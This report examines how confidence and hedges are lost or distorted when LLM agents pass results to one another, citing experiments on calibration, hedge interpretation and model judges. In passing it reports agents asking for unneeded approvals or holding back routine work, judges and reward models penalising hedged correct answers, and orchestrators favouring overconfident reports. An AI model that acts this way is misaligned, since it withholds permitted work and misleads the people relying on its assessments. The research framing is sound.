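
Written sentences can have the same effect. In an invented example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks where the composer of the soundtrack for *The Dark Knight* was born. The film had two composers, Hans Zimmer and James Newton Howard, and the search results may mention both. The agent passes on "Hans Zimmer composed the soundtrack. Hans Zimmer was born in Germany." The next agent can't tell from this that the question had two possible answers.

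A format with room for only one option necessarily hides near-ties, but researchers have to test whether receivers then trust the result too much. Shi and colleagues compared several language models with and without a signal of upstream uncertainty, and report that the signal reduced overconfidence in every model. However, the paper does not explain how they measured overconfidence, what form the signal took or how many cases they tried.

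Lower overconfidence also doesn't necessarily mean better decisions, since a receiver that distrusted everything would never be overconfident. A more convincing test would show that the signal made models check shaky results more often without also making them check solid ones. Kwon's experiment with memory notes helps somewhat, because models were more cautious when a note kept the word "probably".

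Passing on probabilities instead of a chosen action can improve results. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, shows this in theory for a simple setting, then tests it with models that solve mazes together. Models that exchanged well-calibrated probabilities did better than models that exchanged chosen actions, but the advantage could disappear when the probabilities were biased.

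For example, suppose the product codes that the subagent marks "95%" are right only 60% of the time. An orchestrator that trusts the figure will accept them without checking, at an expected cost of $40 each instead of $5.

### An orchestrator that only relays

*Lost in Communication*, from the same conference, tests nearly the simplest possible handoff, in which a subagent replies and an orchestrator relays the reply. The researchers used four standard uncertainty estimators to score how unsure each agent was of its own output. They tested three open-weight models, which anyone can download, on tasks that involved recalling facts, estimating quantities and using tools.

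The orchestrator's uncertainty correlated only weakly with the subagent's, even when the researchers held the relayed content fixed, so rewording probably didn't cause the mismatch. The researchers call this problem "vanishing uncertainty".

A likely reason is that the estimators measure something narrower than what users want to know. Some use the probability that a model gives to each word it writes. Suppose a subagent has to name the year of an event and gives "1964" a probability of 40%. The orchestrator only has to repeat the reply, so it may give "1964" a probability of 99%. Both figures can be reasonable, but only the 40% is about when the event happened. The 99% is about what the reply said, so it would be a mistake to read it as the chance that the year is right.

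A weak correlation shows that the orchestrator's score is a poor guide to the subagent's doubt, but not that the orchestrator makes worse decisions. Noise in the estimators would also weaken the correlation. An orchestrator that compares several reports, unlike one that relays a single reply, might notice a conflict between them and become less sure.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PropUQ-MAS*, propose a formula for the risk that an agent inherits. They assume that an output is wrong if the agent makes its own mistake or accepts a wrong input. For an agent with one sender:

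r = 1 − (1 − u) × (1 − a × s)

Here r is the chance that the output is wrong, u is the chance that the agent makes a mistake of its own, s is the chance that the input was wrong, and a is the chance that the agent accepts a wrong input. Each additional sender adds another factor of the same form as the last one.

Suppose the orchestrator has a 2% chance of making its own mistake and accepts every product code it receives (a = 1).

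- With a code chosen at 95% confidence, the risk is 1 − 0.98 × 0.95 ≈ 7%.
- With a code chosen at 51% confidence, it is 1 − 0.98 × 0.51 ≈ 50%.

An estimator that covers only the orchestrator's own work would give 2% for both. If the orchestrator caught half of the wrong codes it received (a = 0.5), the risk at 51% confidence would fall to about 26%.

The formula treats the sources of error as independent. Nobody knows the value of *a* in advance, so Liu and colleagues ask the model how far it accepted each input and use its answer as *a*.

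They tested how well the method picked out wrong final answers from teams of four agents, built from small open models, that answered maths, medical and programming questions. They scored it by AUROC, the chance that a wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a right one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The final agent's own uncertainty had an average AUROC of about 0.61 over 54 comparisons. Adding the uncertainty inherited from earlier agents raised the average to about 0.67 and helped in 52 of the 54. An agent's own estimate therefore misses some of the risk from upstream, but even the combined score was a weak guide to which answers were wrong.

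### A figure that no longer shows what it qualifies

A confidence figure can also mislead the receiving agent even when it is passed on unchanged. In their survey *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems*, Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use the term "structural flattening" for one version of this, in which the value is kept but is no longer linked to the particular element it qualified.

Suppose the subagent's full record on the cold supplement contains these entries:

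| Claim | Confidence |
|---|---|
| The trial tested product A | 95% |
| The nurses who took it had shorter colds | 90% |
| The supplement caused the difference | 40% |

The form has room for only one finding and one figure, so the orchestrator receives "Supplement shortens colds, confidence 95%". A check for altered numbers would pass this, because the subagent did report 95%. But that figure was the subagent's confidence about which product the trial tested. The subagent thought it more likely than not that the supplement had no effect.

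Xia and colleagues describe three related failures:

- In object drift, a receiver applies doubt about one thing to another. For example, it might treat high confidence that a passage is relevant as high confidence in an answer based on that passage.
- In semantic drift, a conversion changes what the figure means. A search engine's relevance score of 0.9 might become "90% likely", although nobody designed the score as a probability.
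- In role mismatch, a system uses a figure for a weightier decision than it can support. A score might rank answers in the right order but be too high for all of them. It would be fine for deciding which answer to check first, but not for accepting every answer above 0.8 without a check.

Sometimes an agent should explain its doubt instead of sending any single figure. In an example from the survey, an employee asks an AI assistant whether a contractor's laptop can come out of the travel budget. The assistant finds rules for employees but little about contractors. If it reported 60% confidence, the employee would know to be careful, but with a warning like the survey's, that the rules it found barely cover contractors, the employee would also know what to look up or whom to ask.

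A bare confidence figure also doesn't show which evidence it rests on. Suppose two subagents each report 80% confidence, or odds of 4 to 1, that the supplement works. If they read different trials, an orchestrator that started from even odds could reasonably multiply the two odds to get 16 to 1, or about 94%. If they read the same trial, the second report adds almost nothing and the answer should stay near 80%. The orchestrator can't tell which calculation to use unless the reports name their sources.

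Xia and colleagues point out that single figures pass easily between components but carry little information, while ranges and structured records carry more but work only if the next component can read them. Their survey describes how such failures can happen but does not measure how often.

### Can the receiver estimate the doubt for itself?

Instead of inheriting the sender's doubt, a receiver can form its own estimate by checking what it gets for thin evidence or contradictions. Shi and colleagues agree that this is useful and often necessary, but they argue that an estimate made from the choice alone must be the same whenever the choice is the same. Any rule that looks only at the product code "A" has to give the 51% choice and the 95% choice the same score. The receiver may find A implausible for other reasons, but it can't tell from the code that the sender nearly chose B.

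Their experiment gives a rough idea of how much doubt shows in an answer. They had Qwen-1.5B, a very small model, search the web and answer 600 questions that each required several facts. The model tried each question 20 times, and when they grouped its answers by meaning, they found about eight different answers per question on average. They labelled a question uncertain if its answers were widely scattered, then trained a program to predict that label from what a receiver would see.

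Given only the final answer, the program had an AUROC of 0.618, not far above guessing. Adding some record of the model's uncertainty raised this to between 0.667 and 0.874, depending on the form of the record. With only the answer, the program was 70% accurate. By a strict definition, 79% of the questions were highly uncertain, so if the program had to predict those same labels, always guessing "uncertain" would have been more accurate. Knowing a question's labelled difficulty would not have helped, because the highly uncertain share was 78% for easy questions, 82% for medium and 77% for hard.

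This gives the reply only narrow support. The experiment used one weak model and one set of questions, and the receiver was a trained predictor rather than an agent doing a task. It also measured whether the model's answers varied, not whether they were wrong, and a model can give the same wrong answer 20 times.

Real receivers often have more information than the choice alone. For instance, an orchestrator can run the subagent again. Suppose it asks five times which product the nurses took, and the answers vary in line with the subagent's confidence. At 95% confidence, all five answers will agree about 77% of the time (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77), but at 51%, only about 6% of the time (0.51⁵ + 0.49⁵ ≈ 0.06). A few repeats would reveal most near-ties.

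*Semantic Uncertainty-Guided Orchestration in Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a system like this, which samples a worker agent several times on the same prompt and decides what to do next based on how much the answers differ in meaning. Shi and colleagues used repeated runs to identify uncertain questions, so an outsider can evidently recover much of the sender's doubt. But repeated runs multiply the computation and require the original materials. A web page may have changed, or compaction may have removed the passage that made the choice difficult.

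The receiver could also ask the sender how sure it was. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *AgentAsk: Multi-Agent Systems Need to Ask* that multi-agent systems often fail to beat a strong single agent because errors spread between agents. Asking works best while the sender still has its record of the alternatives, because without that record it can only reconstruct an answer.

Another option is to send the evidence with the result. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes a system in which a subagent's message has three parts: its state (progress, uncertainty and obstacles), a request for a change of plan, and the tool results that support the request. Removing any one part lowered the system's success rate on GAIA2, a set of tasks for agents, and removing the evidence lowered it most.

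That result gives the objection some support, because the orchestrator did worse without the material it needed to judge for itself than without the subagent's account of its state. But the account mattered too, and it covered progress and obstacles as well as uncertainty, so the experiment doesn't show how much passing on doubt helps by itself. Each result was also the average of only two runs.

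The reply from Shi and colleagues therefore holds for a receiver that sees only the choice, but it is too strong for one that can read the evidence or repeat the work. A receiver that can do either still has to decide when the effort is worthwhile. In the product example, the $10 check re-estimates the doubt and always finds the right answer, but without the subagent's 51%, the orchestrator has no reason to pay for it on that code rather than the others.

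### What AI companies report

AI companies increasingly recommend splitting work between agents, but their published results mostly measure success and cost. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost*, Anthropic advised customers in July 2026 to use its expensive Claude Fable 5 as a planner that delegates to cheaper Sonnet 5 agents. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, this setup achieved 96% of Fable 5's performance at 46% of the cost. That score would be the same whether or not the subagents' caveats reached the planner, as long as the final answers did not change.

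Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents cooperate well when they treat each other like tools, with defined inputs and outputs. Such a format can hide a near-tie between alternatives unless the output includes a place for doubt. Agents can also become too cautious about acting, which is different from doubting whether a claim is true. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* has advice for users whose agents ask for unnecessary approvals or hold back routine work.

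Doubt did reach the lead agent in one large project. *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026), a Russian news report, describes how 1,000 Claude agents wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. After about 27 minutes, they had proved three of the 60 statements they had to prove, and the helper agents judged 47 of the rest too hard for the time available. The lead agent set those aside, moved almost all the agents to the remaining ten, and returned to the harder ones after the team had proved all ten.

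The doubts were useful for planning but not final. One agent had put the chance of finishing the hardest part below 1%. The lead later assigned about 750 helpers to it, and they split it into 2,418 smaller tasks and proved it. One success doesn't show that the estimate was badly calibrated, especially as the agent made it before the lead committed so many helpers. But if the lead had received "under 1%" without the conditions behind it, it might have taken the figure as settled and given up.

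These were doubts about whether the team could finish, not about whether a finished proof was correct. Lean checked every result, so a helper that was unsure of its proof didn't need to attach a warning. An agent that reports on a trial of a cold supplement has no such checker, and any doubt it leaves out may never reach the people who decide whether to stock the supplement.

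## Does a hedge tell its reader how likely the claim is?

A hedge tells its reader only roughly how likely the claim is. It is worth keeping in a summary or a handoff if it came from real doubt and the reader takes it about as the writer meant it. Language models tend to be less sure when they hedge, but their choice between "possibly" and "probably" is much less informative. People can differ by 20 points or more over how confident a single phrase sounds, and models that grade answers often treat a hedge as a fault.

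### Do models hedge when they are unsure?

*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. The researchers told each model to answer briefly and to use at most one hedge per sentence when uncertain. To estimate how sure the model was, they had it answer the same question several more times and counted the answers that contradicted the first:

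internal confidence = 1 − (contradicting answers ÷ all new answers)

If a model writes "It was probably 1964" and 6 of 20 further answers give another year, its internal confidence is 70%. Averaging this figure over every sentence in which the model wrote "probably" gives the confidence that the word stands for in its answers. The researchers calculated this average for every expression that a model used at least ten times, and counted having no hedge as an expression too.

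Within one set of questions, these averages predicted the model's internal confidence in new sentences with a typical error of 8 to 16 percentage points, depending on the model. On a different set of questions, the error was 12 to 29 points. For several models, the same expression reflected higher confidence on question sets that were easier for the model. If one subagent writes "probably" about an easy question and another writes it about a hard one, the orchestrator should not assume that the word reflects the same confidence in both cases.

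The researchers also checked whether each model ranked its expressions in the same order across sets of questions. In the table, 1 means the orders were identical and 0 means they were unrelated.

| Model | Agreement, counting "no hedge" | Agreement among hedges only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.77 | 0.78 |
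| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.18 |

For four of these five models, much of the apparent consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. The order of the hedges was far less stable.

Different expressions also stood for similar levels of confidence. In Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers, an expression's confidence level typically differed from the average across expressions by 8% of that average, or about 6 points if the average were 80%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the difference was 29%, or about 23 points at the same average, which is enough to separate some hedges from others. Within each model family, larger models used each expression more consistently but generally distinguished less between expressions.

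A model can also be consistently wrong, so internal confidence is not the same as accuracy. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* compared models' wording with the accuracy of their answers on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. The table gives the AUROC, which measures how well the wording separated right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is no better than guessing).

| Model | Plain question | Told to hedge when uncertain |
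|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

The scores slightly overstate how informative the hedges are, because a refusal to answer counted as zero confidence. Even so, the instruction helped every model in the table, Claude Sonnet 4 most of all. With either prompt, GPT-5's wording was almost useless as a guide to how likely a claim was, although it improved when the researchers let the model reason for longer. These models date from 2025 or earlier, but a subagent's hedges are probably still more informative if it is told to include them.

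Both studies cover hedges that models attach to their own answers. They don't show how well "possibly" in an X-ray report reflects the radiologist's doubt, which is what matters when a model summarises the report.

### One phrase, many readings

To build their benchmark, the researchers behind *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* paid online workers to rate how confident short answers sounded, from 0 to 100. Five people rated each answer. These are some of the examples they published:

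| Sentence | Five ratings, lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| "I cannot confirm the specific day, month, and year for that performance." | 25, 30, 35, 40, 45 |
| "If I recall correctly, it might have been 26 October 2021." | 45, 50, 55, 60, 65 |
| "The general consensus is that Cómbita's founding year is 1586." | 60, 65, 70, 75, 80 |
| "The first meeting between Luce and Graham happened in South Carolina." | 70, 75, 78, 80, 85 |
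| "I'm positive that the founding year of Pajarito, Boyacá, is 1853." | 85, 88, 90, 92, 95 |

Five people rated "it might have been" at between slightly below even odds and about two in three. All five ratings were well above the 30 given to "It might have been on April 15 2011" in the instructions' scoring example. The instructions also set the score for refusals at 0, but nobody rated the sentence beginning "I cannot confirm" below 25.

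The ratings probably varied more across the whole survey, since the final benchmark leaves out most of them, including those far from the average. The researchers say either 30% or 70% would be a reasonable reading of "I believe the answer is apple". The workers rated how confident the sentence sounded, and a reader who distrusts the writer might agree that a sentence sounds 70% sure but still give the claim a 40% chance.

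People read such words differently because the words are vague and readers interpret them using what they already expect. "A good chance of snow" suggests a higher probability in January than in October. The seriousness of the outcome also affects how people read them. A patient told they will "possibly" go deaf may suspect the doctor of softening bad news, and so assume a higher risk than if the doctor had said "possibly" about insomnia.

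Intelligence agencies had this problem long before language models existed. In 1951, American analysts wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimate, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

One remedy is a fixed scale that gives each term a numerical range. The table compares the scale that US intelligence agencies use with that of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research.

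| Term | IPCC | US intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not / roughly even chance | 33–66% | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |

A scale like this helps writers within one organisation use words consistently, but it helps readers only if they know it. A 2014 survey in 24 countries by the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues found that people read the IPCC's terms as closer to 50% than its scientists intended. Printing the numerical range beside each term brought readings closer to the scale.

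The two scales also conflict. A claim with a 60% chance of being true is "likely" on the American intelligence scale but "about as likely as not" on the IPCC's. If an agent combines reports from both and copies the word "likely" exactly, the combined report uses one word for two different ranges of probability.

Model judges may use yet another scale. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) ranks "likely" as more assertive than "probable" in its scoring instructions for the judge, while the two words are synonyms on the US intelligence scale. That judge could therefore count swapping one for the other as a change in certainty.

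The phrase list in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* preserves disagreement about what each phrase means by giving it a spread of readings rather than a single number. The method gives a model phrases whose spreads suit the intended confidence, and the model rewrites the answer to match.

### What hedges do to human readers

People respond to hedges, even if they disagree about exactly how strong a hedge is. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people estimate how likely a model's answers were to be right. Participants saw the model's explanation but not its internal confidence.

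The 122 people who saw ordinary explanations could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of about 0.6. The models' internal probabilities had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, so the explanations left out useful information about how likely each answer was to be right.

The other 179 people saw versions that said "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Their confidence in the answer rose as the wording became more certain. Longer explanations also made them more confident, but no better at spotting wrong answers. Readers may therefore trust a shortened report less than the full one, even if it keeps every hedge.

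Steyvers and colleagues had assigned the wording without regard to the model's confidence, so they simulated better hedging by keeping only the cases in which the two matched. People were then better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and their confidence was closer to the models' real accuracy. But they did no better at answering the multiple-choice questions themselves, probably because most knew too little about the subjects to improve on a doubtful answer. A hedge can prompt readers to check a claim, but it helps them decide only if they have some way to check it.

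Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) measured how much the tone of an AI response changes people's beliefs in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*. They showed 304 US adults 24 claims each, half factual and half matters of opinion. Participants rated their belief in each claim from 0 to 100 before and after reading an AI response in one of three tones.

| Tone of the response | Average move towards the AI's position | Trials in which people moved away from it |
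|---|---|---|
| Hedged ("I'm not sure") | 10.6 points | 22.7% |
| Neutral | 15.6 points | 17.6% |
| Confident ("Undoubtedly") | 13.2 points | 17.5% |

(The paper's text gives 45.1% for the last figure, but its own counts work out at 17.5%.)

Only the neutral tone made people significantly more likely to change sides than the hedged tone did. This matters for summaries because models that drop a hedge usually leave a plain statement rather than add a word like "undoubtedly". In this experiment, the plain statement was at least as persuasive as the emphatic one.

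The experiment also shows how an unnecessary hedge can do harm. The AI was right about every factual claim, so every hedge on those claims expressed doubt about a correct answer. A hedge that makes people trust a response less is useful only when the response is wrong.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested this difference. The researchers showed 210 people exchanges from a puzzle game in which a worker places pieces according to a helper's instructions. For one group, they used the correct solution to decide which of the worker's messages to hedge. For another, they hedged about as many messages but chose them by the model's uncertainty, which was only a weak guide to its mistakes.

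Both kinds of hedging made the worker seem much less confident, with average ratings of 58.5 and 56.6 out of 100, compared with 85.5 for generic messages. But people got better at telling right moves from wrong ones only when the hedges were in the right places. The group that saw model-based hedges was an exploratory addition of 42 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Still, the experiment is good evidence that readers can respond to a hedge as intended but learn little from it.

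### What hedges do to model readers

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested whether hedges affect model judges' grades. The researchers took answers that people had marked as correct or incorrect, added phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", and had five models grade them. Each judge also received the reference answer, so it only had to compare the two answers. The table shows how often the judges accepted GPT-4's correct answers.

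| Judge | Without a hedge | With a hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 47.8% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 91.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% |

GPT-4 Turbo was the exception. Human graders were almost unaffected, with 87.3% accuracy on plain answers and 87.0% on hedged ones. Some of the added phrases were strong, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but". A judge might reasonably have treated these as refusals, which could explain part of the effect, though human graders evidently did not treat them that way.

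The judges also compared pairs of answers, one correct and one incorrect. When only the correct answer had a hedge, GPT-4o's error rate rose from 6.7% to 11.7%, and Llama 3 8B chose the wrong answer more than half the time. In another test, Llama 3 70B preferred GPT-4o's answers to the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo's 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% of the time after the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's. Changing the judges' instructions helped but did not solve the problem.

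All five judges are now old, but the newer reward models in *One Bias After Another* have a similar bias, as described earlier. The paper sets out how a competent one should rank answers to a question:

correct and direct ≥ correct but hedged ≥ wrong but hedged ≥ wrong and direct

The reward models tended to reverse the last two.

Hedging can also lower a writer's score when it reflects style rather than doubt. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025) had seven models score job-interview answers that had the same content but were written in either a hedged or a confident style. They chose hedges that were not meant to suggest a lack of knowledge. The confident answers averaged 3.28 on a five-point scale and the hedged ones 2.61, which is about 20% lower. (The abstract's 25.6% seems to come from dividing the difference by the lower score.) Although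 the information was the same, the models slightly more often criticised the hedged candidates for lacking detail, in 60 of 66 interviews compared with 53 for the confident candidates.

*JudgeProfile* (2026) offers some evidence in the other direction. Among the traits it lists as predicting which answers model judges prefer, expressing uncertainty has a small positive association with their choices (0.057), but assertiveness has a stronger one (0.149), as do elaboration and detail. Judges may prefer fuller answers, which can contain more assertions and more doubts.

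Models can still respond to what a hedge means. In the memory experiment described earlier, models granted fewer requests when a note called someone "probably an admin". *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) found that adding "possibly" to statements improved models' calibration more consistently than adding numerical phrases such as "I'm 0% confident". The researchers suggest that models have seen fewer such numerical phrases in training. But expressing doubt about a claim can also lower a judge's opinion of the work behind it.

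An orchestrator also has to judge hedges when it chooses between its subagents' reports. Suppose two subagents investigate a supplement for colds. One writes "It possibly shortens colds, but the only trial had no placebo group", and the other writes "It shortens colds". If the orchestrator picks the more definite report, it passes on the overstatement and discards the warning, without editing either report. A system that keeps choosing this way will come to favour subagents that never express doubt.

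These experiments graded answers rather than subagent reports, so the size of the effect in a real system may differ. A cautious orchestrator could first compare the claims and evidence with the hedges removed from both reports, then use the original wording to decide what to check. This would keep a hedge from counting against a report while preserving the uncertainty it expresses.

### The case against keeping every hedge

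Keeping a hedge isn't useful if the writer hedges out of habit. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* found that how sure models sounded differed most from their internal confidence when they used expressions associated with high internal confidence. The researchers suggest that models may use these expressions automatically. Training can make the habit worse. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, some of the rewards the researchers tried led the model to overuse its "uncertain" marker.

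Too many hedges also make the important ones harder to notice. For example, three writers might each produce a report with 100 claims, 20 of them wrong. A reader has time to check 24 claims and picks them at random from the hedged ones.

| Writer | Wrong claims hedged | Right claims hedged | Errors the reader can expect to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 16 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 16 |
| Hedges nearly everything | 20 of 20 | 70 of 80 | 5.3 |
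| Hedges half at random | 10 of 20 | 40 of 80 | 4.8 |

The second writer hedges every error, but the reader has 90 hedged claims to choose from and so finds only slightly more errors than the 4.8 (24 × 0.2) they would find by ignoring the hedges. A summary that keeps all 90 hedges will be no more useful. On this view, a good summariser should cut the reflexive hedges so that those that express real doubt stand out.

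A summariser seldom knows whether a writer hedges only doubtful claims or hedges out of habit. Both kinds of writer use the same "may", and a single document rarely shows how often its author's hedged claims turned out to be wrong. Knowing the author's habits would help, but even one model's hedges change meaning from one task to another.

The two possible mistakes also have different costs. Let k be the cost of keeping an empty hedge and d the cost of deleting a real one. If the summariser thinks a hedge has probability p of being empty, deleting it is worthwhile only when:

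p × k > (1 − p) × d, or p > d ÷ (k + d)

If deleting a real hedge does nine times as much harm as keeping an empty one, the summariser should be more than 90% sure that a hedge is empty before deleting it. The ratio could be far higher for a possible tumour in an X-ray report, and may be close to one for an email about where to have lunch.

This reply is strong for any single hedge but weaker for a long report, because k grows as hedges are added and each one makes the others easier to overlook. A summariser can reduce the clutter without guessing which doubts are real. It can omit a minor claim along with its hedge, rather than keep the claim and remove only the hedge. It can also shorten "may possibly suggest" to "may", and state a shared limitation once beside the claims it applies to.

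Whoever made the claim should decide which further hedges to remove. A subagent that has just read the trial can still check whether "may" reflects a missing placebo group or only cautious wording. Asking it to hedge only where it has a reason, and to give that reason, should leave the orchestrator with fewer hedges and a better idea of why each one is there.

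## How can confidence be tracked across handoffs?

To track confidence across handoffs, a system has to pass along how uncertain each result is, add the risk of error from later steps, and check the total against how often the final answers are right. The arithmetic is simple, but it depends on accurate estimates, and agents' own are often poor. Several newer methods estimate the risk from repeated runs, the messages agents exchange, or a model's internal state. These have outperformed older estimates in tests, but mostly on questions with known answers, not on the work companies give to teams of agents.

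### Three steps at 90%, 80% and 90%

Suppose the pharmacy chain's system uses three agents. The first identifies the supplement that the nurses took, the second works out what the trial showed, and the third recommends whether to stock it. The first is right 90% of the time, the second 80% and the third 90%. The recommendation is sound only if all three are right.

If the errors are independent, the chance of that is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 65%. If they aren't, it could be anywhere from 60% to 80%. In 100 jobs, the three steps make 10, 20 and 10 errors:

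- If no two errors fall in the same job, they spoil 40 jobs and leave 60 sound.
- If they overlap as much as possible, they all fall in the same 20 jobs and leave 80 sound.

For a chain of n steps with success rates p₁ to pₙ, the limits are:

max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ chance that all are right ≤ the smallest p

As steps are added, the possible range for overall confidence soon becomes too wide to be useful. If ten steps are each 90% likely to be correct, the chance that all ten are correct could be anywhere from 0% to 90%, depending on how their errors are related. If the errors are independent, the chance is about 35%.

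For two steps, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, give the exact answer in terms of the correlation ρ between the two successes:

P(both right) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

If two steps have success rates of 90% and 80%, the chance that both succeed is 0.72 + 0.12ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their successes. A correlation of 0.5 would raise that chance from 72%, the figure for independent steps, to 78%. With more than two steps, the correlations between pairs are not enough to determine the chance that all of them succeed.

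Now suppose the third agent ends its report with "90% confident". A manager who takes this as the chance that the recommendation is right will expect 10 bad recommendations in 100, but will get about 35. The 90% is accurate for the third agent's own step, but the manager has applied it to the whole chain.

Each agent could report its confidence on the condition that all the earlier steps were right. The third agent, for example, could write "90%, if the product and the trial result I received are right". The lead agent can then multiply the figures without assuming that the errors are independent. If the figures are accurate, the result is exact, because the condition already accounts for any link between the errors. The calculation assumes that no later agent corrects an earlier mistake, so the result will be too low for a team that checks its work.

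Even if an agent is well calibrated at each step, multiplying its confidence levels can give the wrong overall probability when the steps aren't independent. Lin and colleagues give the example of two steps that each succeed half the time. An agent that always says 50% is perfectly calibrated on both, and multiplying gives a 25% chance that both succeed. But the actual chance is 50% if the steps always succeed together, and 0% if one succeeds only when the other fails.

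### Locating the loss

Two standard measures show how well stated confidence matches the truth, and a developer can apply them before and after a handoff.

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Calibration error uses claims grouped by stated confidence. It is the average gap between each group's average confidence and the share of its claims that were right, weighted by group size.

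Suppose a subagent reports 20 claims, 15 of which are right. A lead agent copies them into its notes, and a third agent writes the final report from those notes. No agent changes what the claims say, so the same 15 are right at every stage, but the confidence with which they are stated changes.

| Stage | Stated confidence | Claims that were right | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
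| Subagent's report | 90% for ten claims, 60% for the other ten | 9 of 10 and 6 of 10 | 0 | 0.165 |
| Lead agent's notes | 75% for all 20 | 15 of 20 | 0 | 0.188 |
| Final report | 90% for all 20 | 15 of 20 | 0.15 | 0.210 |

The first Brier score is (9 × 0.1² + 1 × 0.9² + 6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²) ÷ 20 = 0.165. In the final report, the calibration error is 0.90 − 0.75 = 0.15.

Calibration error did not rise at the first handoff, but the Brier score rose at both. It rose at the first because the lead agent's notes no longer separated the reliable claims from the shaky ones. Someone with time to check ten claims would find four errors in the subagent's 60% group, but could expect only 2.5 when choosing from the notes. The Brier score rose again at the second handoff because of added overconfidence.

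The comparison has to use the same claims at every stage. If the lead agent had dropped the ten shaky claims, its scores would have improved even if it had handled confidence badly. Developers also need to know which claims are correct, so they can mostly run the comparison on test tasks or past jobs. They first have to convert phrases such as "probably" into numbers, and people disagree about which numbers to use. A real test would need far more than 20 claims, because small groups make the calibration error look larger than it is.

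### How good are agents' own figures?

Lin and colleagues tested whether an agent's stated confidence is accurate enough to use. At every step of a task, they had the agent state how sure it was of its current action and how likely it was to succeed in the end. They compared the forecast of eventual success with the running product of the step confidences, and compared both with a crude baseline based only on the number of steps taken.

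One task was HotpotQA, in which an agent had up to six steps to answer a question that needs several facts. The other was ALFWorld, in which an agent had up to 50 steps to complete a chore in a simulated household. As before, an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Agent and task | AUROC: forecast | AUROC: product | AUROC: step count | Calibration error: forecast | Calibration error: product | Calibration error: step count |
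|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, HotpotQA | 0.591 | 0.630 | 0.562 | 0.125 | 0.084 | 0.046 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, ALFWorld | 0.533 | 0.732 | 0.755 | 0.209 | 0.193 | 0.021 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ALFWorld | 0.293 | 0.662 | 0.768 | 0.650 | 0.093 | 0.009 |

In the household tasks, step counts predicted outcomes better than the agents' forecasts did on both measures. Failing runs tended to continue towards the limit while successful ones ended early, so a high step count suggested failure. Llama's forecasts were misleading because they tended to be more confident in the runs that failed.

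The researchers had fitted the step-count baseline to the outcomes of other runs, which gave it an advantage in calibration. When they adjusted the forecasts in a similar way, the calibration errors nearly vanished, but the forecasts were still much worse than the step count at separating good runs from bad ones.

Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 72% of the same HotpotQA questions correctly, against 66% for Qwen2.5 32B, but its forecasts had about twice the calibration error, at 0.248. The forecasts still ranked Gemini's runs better than step count did. Gemini usually finished in two or three steps, and ranking its runs by step count was no better than guessing.

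The forecasts also shifted toward overconfidence as runs went on. In the household tasks, Qwen's forecasts were about 12 points too low over the first ten steps and 42 points too high over the last ten. An average over the whole run would hide much of this change, so developers should measure calibration separately at early and late handoffs. Agents also gave little warning of their errors. Qwen's average confidence in its action was 86% at the step where it made its first error, and only 10% of the runs with an error succeeded.

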